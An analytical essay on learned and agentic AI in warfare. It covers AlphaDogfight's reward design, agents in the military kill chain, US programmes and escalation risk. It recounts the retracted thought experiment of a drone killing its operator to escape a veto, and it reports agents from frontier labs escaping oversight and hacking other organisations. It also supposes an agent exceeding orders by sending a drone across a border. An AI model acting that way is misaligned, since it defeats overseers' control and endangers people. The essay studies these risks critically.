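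The winner was Falco, from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said Falco's reward depended on the angle between its nose and the target, the distance to the target, and some terms built from those. Heron's lead engineer, quoted by Tech Monitor, said Falco accumulated 31 years of simulated flying and trained against 102 other programs. It beat Aurora Flight Sciences' entry 17 to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed's 16 to 4 in the final, then beat a human F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, 5 to 0.

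Falco mainly attacked head-on with its gun as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Heron never programmed this tactic. Darcey thinks the programs in training had become so good at ordinary manoeuvres that their fights ended in draws, so those that opened with a head-on shot won more often, and Heron kept the winners.

Lockheed's entry is a better test of this because it contained several separately trained policies. One, called Control Zone, earned reward for getting behind its opponent and lost reward for letting the opponent get behind it. Two "shooter" policies earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. All three used the same kind of network and the same learning method. The comparison is imperfect because the shooters' reward also lacked terms for closing in from behind and for not getting too close,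 and the policies trained from different starting positions. But Pope and colleagues attribute the attacks from all sides to a reward that ignored whether the shooter was behind its opponent.

### Did Falco break the rules?

Popular accounts often say that Falco won by ignoring safety rules that its human opponent obeyed. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020) sets one such rule, a minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft in most air-to-air training. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that training rules also forbid gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which excludes head-on attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the distance rule prevents collisions and is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

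But the simulator did not include these limits, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely". Banger was free to do what Falco did, but he said that habits from years of training had made him uncomfortable with flying that close or taking that shot. The simulated fights also went down to 1,000 feet, below the 5,000-foot floor that the Air Force instruction sets for unrestricted manoeuvring.

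So Falco used attacks that training rules forbid, but it was not disobeying instructions, because those rules were not in its reward or its simulator. Whether this counts as misspecification depends on what the designers wanted, since the reward did not distinguish between practice and war. In a practice fight against a real pilot, the tactic could be fatal. In a war, Banger said, he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy".

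The 5–0 score should be treated with caution. Falco received perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset. Javorsek, quoted in Verdict, warned that the program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" in the simulation. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. This second result makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an artefact, because both programs learned in the same simulator.

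DARPA and the Air Force later put learned programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights, including dogfights against a human pilot, in which the safety pilots never had to take over. On 2 May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force flew in an AI-piloted F-16, a flight that Johns Hopkins APL helped to prepare. These flights show that learned programs can control a real fighter, but the Air Force has not said who won the dogfights, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the programs' advantage in simulation carried over to real aircraft.

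### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known example of a misspecified reward in a weapon comes from a simulation that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. A human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

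News outlets reported this as the result of a simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run it. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place. The story is therefore not evidence that this happened, even in a simulation.

The thought experiment has some value, because a veto does lower the score a drone can earn if the reward counts only destroyed missiles. But it leaves out how the drone would learn to attack its operator. Trial-and-error training can teach this only if the simulator contains an operator the program can attack, and if some runs in which it does so end with a higher score. The AlphaDogfight simulator contained only two aircraft, so no reward could have produced this result there. A designer who did include a vulnerable operator would presumably notice the attacks in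 the results before anyone fielded the drone. The worry is more serious for systems that can work out a plan without having practised it.

### An enemy who shapes the input

An enemy, unlike weather or terrain, will deliberately try to fool a recognition system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre retells a DARPA official's story about a robot that was supposed to detect people. Engineers spent six days training it on a group of Marines walking around. Then eight Marines tried to reach it without being detected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. This is an anecdote, not a published trial, but it is easy to believe that the software had learned to detect Marines walking rather than people in general.

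A human sentry would probably have noticed the box. Decoys and camouflage have long fooled people, and they fool hand-written rules too. But a trick that fools a trained system may be one that no human reviewer would think to look for. Computer scientists have known since 2013 that they can make an image network mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. This is harder on a battlefield than in a laboratory, because the attacker usually needs some knowledge of the network and the trick has to work from many angles and distances. A trick that works against one weapon can also work against every copy of it, because the copies share their software.

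Enemies can also probe for weaknesses during a fight. In the last round against Falco, Banger took the fight down to the minimum altitude. In earlier trials, according to Aviation Week, Heron's programs had broken that limit almost half the time when on the defensive. The tactic was sensible, but it failed because Heron had since fixed the fault through training.

### Frozen models and changing ones

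Most fielded models are probably frozen, meaning that engineers train them and install them with fixed weights, which stay the same until someone replaces them. Harari's phrase "learns and changes by itself" suggests a weapon that changes from day to day, which a frozen model does not do. No public count shows how many military systems are frozen, but armed forces have a reason to prefer them, since they can't certify something that keeps changing. In 2021, Pope and colleagues described the autopilots and terrain-avoidance software then in use as rule-based, with no learning at all.

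AlphaDogfight supports the objection. The programs were not allowed to learn during the trial events, so Falco did not change during its match with Banger. Banger did learn, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he survived longer in each successive round.

So Harari's phrase "learns by itself" overstates what many systems do, but most of the risk remains even when a model's weights never change. Distribution shift, a bad reward and an enemy's tricks can all still make the model fail. Freezing the weights makes the enemy's tricks more dangerous, because the model cannot adapt to an enemy who has found its weakness.

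It matters a good deal more for testing, because what an earlier test is worth depends on what has changed since.

| What changes after the test | What the earlier test still supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the model | Claims about the conditions that the testers tried, for as long as the battlefield resembles them |
| The weights, when engineers retrain the model between missions | Claims about the previous version. The new one needs its own tests, including on tasks the old one did well |
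| The weights or a stored memory, while the system is in use | Claims about the system as it was on the day of the test |

Even a frozen model can behave differently on different hardware. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks with identical inputs on two kinds of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The program issued commands 50 times per simulated second, so the differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The researchers fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. Still, testing the model on one computer had not fully established how it would behave on another, and an armed force that replaces a drone's processor could easily overlook this.

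Retraining can also make a system worse. Lockheed's team entered version 9b of its program in the final, and that version had a better overall record than the later versions 11a and 11b. The team knew this only because it ran every version through the same 100 fights against each of three opponents.

Change during use is the hardest case, and it no longer requires a change to the weights. An AI agent with a stored memory keeps notes or records from one session to the next, and these affect what it does later. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that such an agent is not the same test subject from one week to the next, even without an announced update. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, such as that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays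 current. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight. Testers may then complete every required test without good grounds to predict how the system will behave in the field.

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues think that broad claims about such systems cannot yet be supported. They recommend making narrower claims, such as that an agent performs acceptably within a defined mission, monitoring the agent in service, and stating a date or condition on which the test evidence expires.

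The paper is convincing about where the problem lies, but it reviews methods and doesn't measure agents in service, so it doesn't show whether an agent's test results stay valid for a week or a year. It also explicitly excludes older kinds of machine learning, so it isn't evidence against an image recogniser that no longer learns.

### The case for learned systems

The alternatives to learned behaviour also fail. Patriot, following hand-written rules, misidentified a Tornado, and the crew of the *Vincennes* misreported what their display showed. For some jobs, writing rules isn't a serious option. Nobody has written good rules for recognising a vehicle in a photograph from any angle and in any light, but trained networks do this routinely. If a trained recogniser makes fewer mistakes than the rules or the tired analyst it replaces, refusing to use it will lead to more deaths.

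AlphaDogfight gives some support to this case. In November 2019, the competing programs struggled to keep their aircraft in the air. Nine months later, the best of them could beat an instructor with over 2,000 hours in the F-16. They had also outgrown hand-written opponents. Lockheed's team started its programs against scripted opponents it considered easy, and brought in harder ones once a program was winning more than half its fights. Heron's engineers credited much of Falco's success to smooth control, which kept the opponent inside the cone for fractions of a second longer. Better aim could also mean fewer stray shots.

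But Falco never had to identify the enemy. Tim Grayson, a director at DARPA, described dogfighting to Aviation Week as "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well". Most wrongful attacks happen because a person or system misidentifies a target, in conditions that are far from closed. To establish whether a trained system does better than human analysts in those conditions, a test would have to give both the same images and time limit, use images from a place and season that the training data did not cover, and measure both the number and the severity of errors. No armed force has published such a comparison for a weapon in use.

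Another benefit often cited in the same argument has little to do with learning. Brookings cites Lewis's suggestion that an uncrewed system could wait, or move closer to check a target, because losing a machine is better than killing the wrong person. A drone with hand-written rules could do that just as well, while a trained one would do it only if its designers had rewarded patience, or at least had not penalised losing the aircraft too heavily.

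## Systems that choose their own steps toward a goal

An AI agent can take on a task that nobody anticipated, because a person can give it a goal in ordinary language and leave it to find the steps. An image recogniser, by contrast, does only the task its engineers trained it to do. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* gives the example of a trip to Italy, where a chatbot might suggest the best time to visit, whereas an agent would go on to book the flights and the hotel.

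Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, gives a military example. (Jovana Davidovic is a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, and the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) A commander thinks there is a hostage on one of several trucks and tells an agent to work out which one. The agent would go through a loop, roughly as follows:

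1. **Read the order.** The language model receives the commander's sentence, along with background such as a map, a list of available sensors and notes from earlier work.
2. **Plan.** It breaks the goal into smaller tasks, such as locating each truck, collecting recent images, and looking for anything that matches the hostage's description.
3. **Act through software.** The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into commands, which might search a database or point a drone's camera at the road.
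4. **Observe.** The results go back to the model. In Davidovic's example, three cameras have picked up a small amount of blue on one truck, which fits the hostage's clothing.
5. **Replan or stop.** If the evidence looks too thin, the agent orders another search, perhaps with a different sensor. Otherwise it reports an answer or asks the commander what to do.

The agent also makes smaller interpretations along the way. If a radar reports a truck moving at 45 miles per hour and a camera reports one moving at 38, the agent may infer that both are tracking the same truck and that one sensor is lagging. With older software, programmers had to write a rule for each such pair of sensors and know the goal in advance. They could set an alarm for anything that crossed a perimeter, but a commander could not tell the software halfway through an operation to start looking for a hostage.

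These systems appeal to armed forces that have more information than their analysts can handle. Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on one interpretation. Suppose there are five trucks, each equally likely to carry the hostage, so the odds for any one truck are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a camera picks up blue on a truck 60% of the time if the hostage is aboard and 10% of the time if not. Each independent sighting then multiplies the odds by 6. One sighting gives odds of 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. Three give

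odds = (1/4) × 6 × 6 × 6 = 54, or a probability of 54/55 ≈ 98%

But if all three cameras saw a blue tarpaulin on the truck, the three sightings are no more evidence than one, and the probability is still 60%. Someone has to judge whether the sightings are independent, and here the agent does. A commander who sees only "98%" may send a rescue team to that truck without knowing that a judgment was needed.

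### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic argues that the features that make agents useful for this work also take judgment away from people. She distinguishes epistemic authority, the right and duty to form the beliefs a decision rests on, from normative authority, the right and power to make choices that matter morally or legally. She thinks four features of agents move one or both from humans to machines.

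| Feature | What an agent can do with it | The judgment that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor, or proceed at a lower confidence level, without going back to the operator | When the evidence is good enough, and when to ask a human |
| Interpretation | Reconcile a drone video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel | What the evidence means |
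| Goal-directedness | Turn an order to keep control of the air over a sector into smaller tasks, and reorder them when a new aircraft appears | What the order requires in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Raise the threat level of a quiet area because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush | Which past events bear on the present case |

(Initiative in the broader sense used so far covers both her "initiative" and her "goal-directedness".)

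Earlier systems also had to ask for human input, but engineers fixed when they did so. An agent might recall that tree shade had changed the apparent colour of a type of vehicle before, and carry on without asking a human, even though it is less confident than it would normally need to be. Davidovic adds that even if designers write explicit rules about when to consult a human, a language model will interpret those rules.

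Memory makes an agent's mistakes harder to recognise. The agent may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then cannot tell whether the agent used relevant information from its memory or got one of the situations wrong.

Davidovic accepts that many complex systems are opaque and make it hard to assign responsibility. Her stronger claim depends on the requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the draft text on autonomous weapons that states are negotiating at the UN. States disagree about what this involves, so she proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation for what happened and its justification.

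She argues that a force's choice of target depends largely on how the data was gathered and combined. If an agent did that work, the agent's actions are the main explanation for the strike. Human judgment therefore falls below the minimum, even if people were present throughout. She concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents in lethal operations now or in the foreseeable future.

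Her claim covers only some agents, chiefly those that combine data and manage battles where the outcome may be lethal. Other agents may remain compatible with human control. She also discusses Lattice, software from the American defence company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors and weapons into a single picture, recommends actions, and can pass orders to drones. Lattice does the kind of work her claim covers, but she finds no public evidence that it runs on a language-model agent, and she says it is unclear how far such uses have progressed in practice.

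I think the weak point is the step from moving some judgment to making what remains ineffectual.

Davidovic calls her conclusion fairly intuitive, because displacing a person's judgment means making it insignificant to the outcome. That follows only if the displacement is nearly complete. In the truck example, the commander still chose to look for the hostage and then decided to send a team. Anyone explaining a raid on the wrong truck would mention both the miscounted sightings and the commander's decision to act on a percentage without asking where it came from.

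Designers can also keep some decisions away from the model. A program can block a command to fire until a person approves it, however the language model interprets the rules. Davidovic recommends building parts of the system that language models do not interpret. This limits autonomy but does not address her main worry, because the person giving approval still relies on evidence that the agent selected.

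### Three places to put the human

Davidovic considers three objections, each of which locates enough human judgment somewhere else.

Critics might point to the people who design and test an agent before anyone deploys it. She agrees that humans need not make every decision, but replies that when they are too far removed from the result, their judgment no longer explains it. An agent that rewrites its plan as circumstances change may do things that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain. She does not settle how far is too far, which she considers one of the most important questions in the debate. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports her view that developers have a responsibility for the actions of any AI system they create. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be at fault for releasing a product even if it could not have predicted the product's particular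 acts.

People could also supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this objection seriously, but thinks an agent makes too many decisions too quickly for anyone to follow. A second AI system would have to monitor it, and that system would also have to make interpretations. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the software was performing as expected, not whether there was a hostage on the truck. This argument is convincing for continuous monitoring, but less so for checks on a few important points, such as every change to the list of suspected targets, which a person might have time to examine.

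The most natural objection is that a human still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic responds by comparing that human to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's report. The officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. Although she signed the papers, she made the mistake mainly because the officer left out the video.

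The comparison shows that a final signature can be worth very little, but not that it always is. A good prosecutor would ask whether the suspect had an alibi. The signature's value depends on whether the person signing has the time and access to examine evidence they weren't given.

Davidovic rejects a ban on these uses as unrealistic. As a fallback, she proposes no longer treating human sign-off as the main safeguard where it can't work, developing better tests, and limiting how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome.

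### Would a staff officer be any different?

The prosecutor's problem cannot come from AI alone, because the police officer in Davidovic's comparison is human. Commanders have the same problem with their staffs. Suppose the commander gives the order about the trucks to an intelligence officer instead. The officer decides which cameras to use, which reports to believe, what the commander really wants, and when to interrupt a meeting. She lets her memory of an earlier ambush influence her. She may also mistakenly count the same blue tarpaulin three times. Her work has all four of Davidovic's features, and armies encourage them, since commanders often state an aim and leave subordinates to work out the means.

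Commanders already lose much of this control when they delegate to an officer. But the officer is a person, so human judgment still explains the outcome, and the officer passes Davidovic's minimum test, which the agent fails. Whether that matters depends on why people want human judgment. Davidovic lists four purposes: safety, attributing responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. The difference is large for responsibility, because a court can try an officer but not an agent. Whether officers are safer has to be settled by evidence, and a careful agent could turn out to make fewer mistakes than a tired officer.

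The officer and the agent also differ in practical ways. A commander has usually worked with the officer, knows roughly what she gets wrong, and can ask her how sure she is. People who share a language and training also share many unstated limits, so nobody has to tell the officer that she may not break into an ally's computers to find the trucks. She handles perhaps a few dozen reports an hour, while an agent may handle thousands, and copies of it in other headquarters may repeat its mistakes.

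An advantage of the agent here is that it can keep a complete log of every search and command. Investigators could use the log to discover that the three cameras had seen the same tarpaulin, whereas an officer might not remember how she had reached her count.

A broad order creates a familiar problem whether a person or an AI agent receives it. An agent adds scale, less familiar errors, and the lack of anyone between the order and the action who can answer for the choices. An argument that this is a new kind of failure would have to show that agents cross limits a competent officer would have understood without being told.

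### What the US military has announced

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), issued on 9 January, set up seven "pace-setting projects" and required initial demonstrations within six months. One project, Agent Network, covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI. A third, Enterprise Agents, covers office work.

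Four days later the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards. It wanted an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for groups of uncrewed vehicles (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said he wanted people to work "the way they already command", in plain language, without clicking through menus.

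This was a contest for prototypes. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the company Primordial said it had field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators, but called making the orchestrator clever enough a complex technical challenge. OpenAI joined two of the competing companies. Unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or in targeting. Translation can still involve interpretation, since "Keep them away from the bridge" could mean blocking a road or firing on whoever uses it.

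Agent Network went further in June. The network's agents would give commanders options within seconds, the Department of War promised in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Officials said the first uses would be in military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This statement about autonomy leaves Davidovic's question open, because an agent that chooses which options a commander sees has already done some of the selecting.

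People easily confuse these plans with two other kinds of system that are in use. One is the Maven Smart System, which combines data for targeting. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that the system had helped cut the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours during the campaign against Iran. This testimony from the official responsible for the programme is evidence about speed, but it does not establish that an agent chose any of the steps.

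The other is a set of agents at Army Cyber Command. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that they had trained in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and then begun working on the Army's own network, according to Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Their roles include both attacking and defending networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Eubank said a human remained in the loop for all of the work for now, and that the command would let agents do more on their own as they proved themselves.

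| System | What it is for | Publicly known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Combining data for targeting | In use, including against Iran |
| Army Cyber Command agents | Network analysis, defence and attack | At work on the Army's network, with human checks |
| Agent Network | Giving commanders options | Launched in June, with testing to continue during development and fielding |
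| Drone orchestrator | Plain-language control of drone groups | Prototype contest |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | A new military command | Proposed |

The last row comes from Vincent (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reported in December that officials had set deadlines for working out the plan. Even the word "agent" in an announcement can mislead. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* warns that industry is largely writing the term's definition, and that inconsistent definitions undermine testing and oversight.

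The Pentagon's plans for such systems are clearer than its current use of them. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine, and NDTV published the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes humans as initiating actions now, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Some members of Congress want to extend the existing directive on autonomous weapons to planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Their bill, which had not become law as of June, would cover the earlier steps that concern Davidovic.

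The January strategy also makes careful testing harder. It tells the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and it calls for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Replacing models this often will repeatedly make earlier test evidence out of date.

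Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars could have a similar effect by rewarding hasty deployment and leading understaffed governments to hand more powers to AI systems. They call this the most speculative part of their work, and it depends on such governments obtaining very capable systems. The American strategy suggests that rivalry can produce the same pressure without a war.

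### Agents that went beyond their assignment

The drone that killed its operator was a thought experiment. Lawrence, however, mentions real, high-profile incidents in which agents from frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models) escaped human oversight and hacked other organisations.

How much such an incident reveals depends on the task the agents had been given. If their developer had set them a hacking exercise, it had asked for the skill and the general kind of behaviour, and the agents' error would be that they attacked a real target. If the agents had been doing office work, the break-in would be much stronger evidence of a new kind of failure.

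If an agent misbehaves after testers have switched off its safeguards, the result shows what the model tends to do without them, but it does not show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

The incidents show that agents can escape their overseers' control even when developers have strong reasons to contain them, so the worry is hard to dismiss as science fiction. They are much weaker evidence of how often a military agent would do the same, because an agent that sorts intelligence, for example, has a different task, different permissions and perhaps different safeguards.

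Army Cyber Command's agents are the nearest military equivalent, since they also work on networks. Eubank said that none of them "have strayed to this point", and he credited a tight framework in which the command treats each agent like a human operator with basic permissions. This is only mildly reassuring, because he did not say how many tasks the agents had completed. If an agent completes *n* similar, independent tasks without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at the usual 95% confidence level), so a clean record over 300 tasks is compatible with one incident in every 100. The command also plans to loosen the restrictions over time, and a record earned under tight restrictions is weaker evidence of how the agents will behave once they are loosened.

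Military networks may be better separated from the outside world than company networks, and officers may watch more closely. But a military agent may have access to things that no commercial agent can reach. The agent looking for the hostage could exceed its orders without using a weapon, for example by sending a surveillance drone across a border to get a better view of the trucks.

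## How a machine's unordered act can widen a conflict

Suppose an AI agent sends a surveillance drone across a border for a better view of some trucks. The air-defence officers on the other side see a foreign military aircraft in their airspace. They cannot tell that nobody ordered the flight, and they have to decide quickly whether to shoot.

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of escalation, which Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer set out in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not expect its action to cross a rival's threshold, and accidental when it comes from a mistaken or unauthorised act. An attack that nobody ordered is accidental, but the other side's retaliation may be deliberate. Such an attack widens a conflict only if the other side responds.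 Its machines may retaliate before anyone has had time to think, or its leaders may retaliate because they believe that their enemy chose to attack.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level.

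American regulators later traced the start of the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few new buyers. Then the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to recover.

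Some researchers dispute how much that one sale mattered, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the same market that day. But nobody has suggested that any of the firms wanted such a crash.

In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre applies the episode to war. He warns of a "flash war" in which machines react to each other faster than people can follow, with nothing like the circuit breakers regulators use to halt trading. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes how two trading programs can lock into a loop in which each sale triggers another. It warns that with rival weapons, a commander could not be certain when his own side's machines would fire first, either because of a glitch or because they had adopted an unforeseen strategy of striking early.

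Several things limited the damage in 2010, and most of them have no good equivalent in war.

| What limited the damage in the market | Nearest equivalent in war |
|---|---|
| The exchange could halt trading for everyone at once | Each side can halt only its own weapons |
| Exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices | Nobody can cancel a strike that has killed people |
| Regulators could collect records from all the firms | Each side keeps its records secret |
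| The firms all wanted a working market the next day | Each side may want the other to lose |

Markets also lacked some of these protections until after the crash, when regulators added a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Armed forces may find it harder to learn from an accident in this way. Leys argues that each side will keep deploying newer systems to gain an advantage, so lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to their successors.

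In other ways the analogy makes war look too much like trading. A trade is only a message, and a program can send thousands in a second, whereas missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of them. The analogy fits cyber operations much better, since they also consist of messages and need no ammunition.

Even automatic halts work differently in war than in markets. In 2010 many trading firms' own systems paused automatically when prices moved strangely, which took buyers out of the market and made some shares fall further. A weapon that stops firing reduces the total violence, but it may leave its own side exposed, so a commander has much less reason to stop alone than an exchange has to stop everyone.

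### Why some exchanges grow and others die away

Speed by itself does not make an exchange of fire grow. A simple model with invented numbers shows what does.

In a simple model, two automated forces face each other, and each responds to an attack with one *g* times as large. If the first shot has size 1, the first reply has size *g*, the second *g*², and the *n*-th *g*ⁿ. There is one reply every second.

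| *g* | Size of the reply after 10 seconds | Size of the reply after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 237 |

At *g* = 1.2, force grows about 237-fold over 30 replies, which take half a minute. If the two sides replied once a day instead, the same growth would take a month, and either government could call off the exchange on any of those days. When *g* is below 1, for example 0.9, the exchange dies away, and faster machines only end it sooner.

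Faster exchanges leave people less time to intervene. If each reply multiplies the force by *g*, the machines reply every *t* seconds, and people need *T* seconds to stop the exchange, the force grows by a factor of *g* to the power *T*/*t* before it stops. With *g* = 1.2 and a halt after 10 seconds, the force grows by a factor of about 6 at one reply a second and about 38 at two replies a second.

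The two sides can have different values of *g*, and each pair of replies multiplies the force by the product of the two. If one side answers with 1.5 times the force it sees and its opponent answers with 0.6 times, the product is 0.9 and the exchange shrinks. An opponent that answers with 0.8 times is also showing restraint, but the product is 1.2 and the exchange grows.

Errors of perception can have the same effect. Suppose both sides want to answer with 90% of the force they have suffered, but both overestimate the incoming attack by a third. Each then replies with 0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2 times the true force, so each attack is larger than the last, even though the same rules would make the attacks shrink if both sides judged them accurately.

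The model leaves out a great deal. Real forces cannot grow 237-fold in 30 seconds, because the weapons within range run out and someone must then decide whether to send more. In the model, every reply also gives the enemy something to answer, which is not true of some of the fastest weapons in use. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships can fire automatically at incoming missiles, Leys explains, because the ship could be lost while the crew waited for approval. But Phalanx destroys the missile, not the launcher, so a correct shot does not continue the exchange. A system that automatically fired back at the launcher would continue it.

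None of this requires learning or initiative, since engineers could write a disastrous response rule by hand. Learning makes the problem harder to find, because nobody can determine *g* by inspecting a trained policy, and a policy that behaves as if *g* were 0.9 in testing may behave as if it were 1.2 against a new opponent.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz considers both sides of whether armed forces would hand over the response to machines. If AI makes conventional war faster, leaders may fear losing before they have time to decide anything. They might then let commanders use nuclear weapons without asking, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. But he also points out that militaries want reliable weapons, test them strictly, and usually try not to limit their own options. The United States declared in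 2022 that a human would remain in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Horowitz thinks the outcome depends largely on whether a country is confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an enemy's first strike. A country with that confidence has little reason to automate dangerously. His argument is persuasive, but he recognises that AI could also reduce this confidence by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers.

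### What the other side infers

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a missile that landed near the town of Mian Channu in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan asked why India had not warned it immediately, and demanded a joint investigation. India investigated alone and, in August, dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

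No AI was involved, but this is a rare public example of an unordered launch between two nuclear powers. The incident ended well, probably because nobody died and the two countries were not in the middle of a crisis. If both armies had been mobilising, the same missile would have looked much more like an attack. Pakistan was also right to treat India's first explanation, a technical fault, as incomplete, since Indian officers turned out to be involved.

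The victim of an attack can generally see the damage, where the weapon came from and perhaps what kind it was. It has to guess whether the enemy's government ordered the attack, an officer exceeded his authority, or a machine went wrong. If a machine did go wrong, the attacker can say so, but a government that had ordered the attack might make the same claim.

A short calculation shows how little such a statement is worth. Suppose the victim starts by thinking an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. An innocent government would certainly blame the machine, and a guilty one would do so 80% of the time. After hearing the excuse, the victim should put the probability of an accident at

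1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 56%

which is barely more than before. Now suppose the attacker also grounds every weapon of the same type, which an innocent government would certainly do but a guilty one would do only 10% of the time, because it needs the weapons. The probability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. An explanation convinces an opponent when it comes with something that a guilty government would find expensive. These numbers are invented, and in a real crisis even an innocent government might refuse to ground weapons that it thought it was about to need.

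The weapon's log might show investigators on its own side whether anyone ordered the act. An opponent has much less reason to trust the log, since the accused government would be supplying it in its own defence and could have altered it. Handing over a full log might also show the enemy how the weapon finds its targets. Leys objects more simply that an explanation has limited use if the malfunction has already led to fighting.

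Even if the victim believes that no one ordered the attack, that might not calm it much. Copies of a weapon share the same software faults, so the victim may reasonably fear more attacks and decide to destroy the other copies before they strike.

An uncrewed Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 shows how a government's explanation can be rejected even if part of it is true. China said that the balloon was a civilian craft that winds had blown off course. The US government called it a spy balloon, postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing and shot the balloon down. American officials later told reporters that wind might well have pushed it off its intended route, so China may have been telling the truth about the route.

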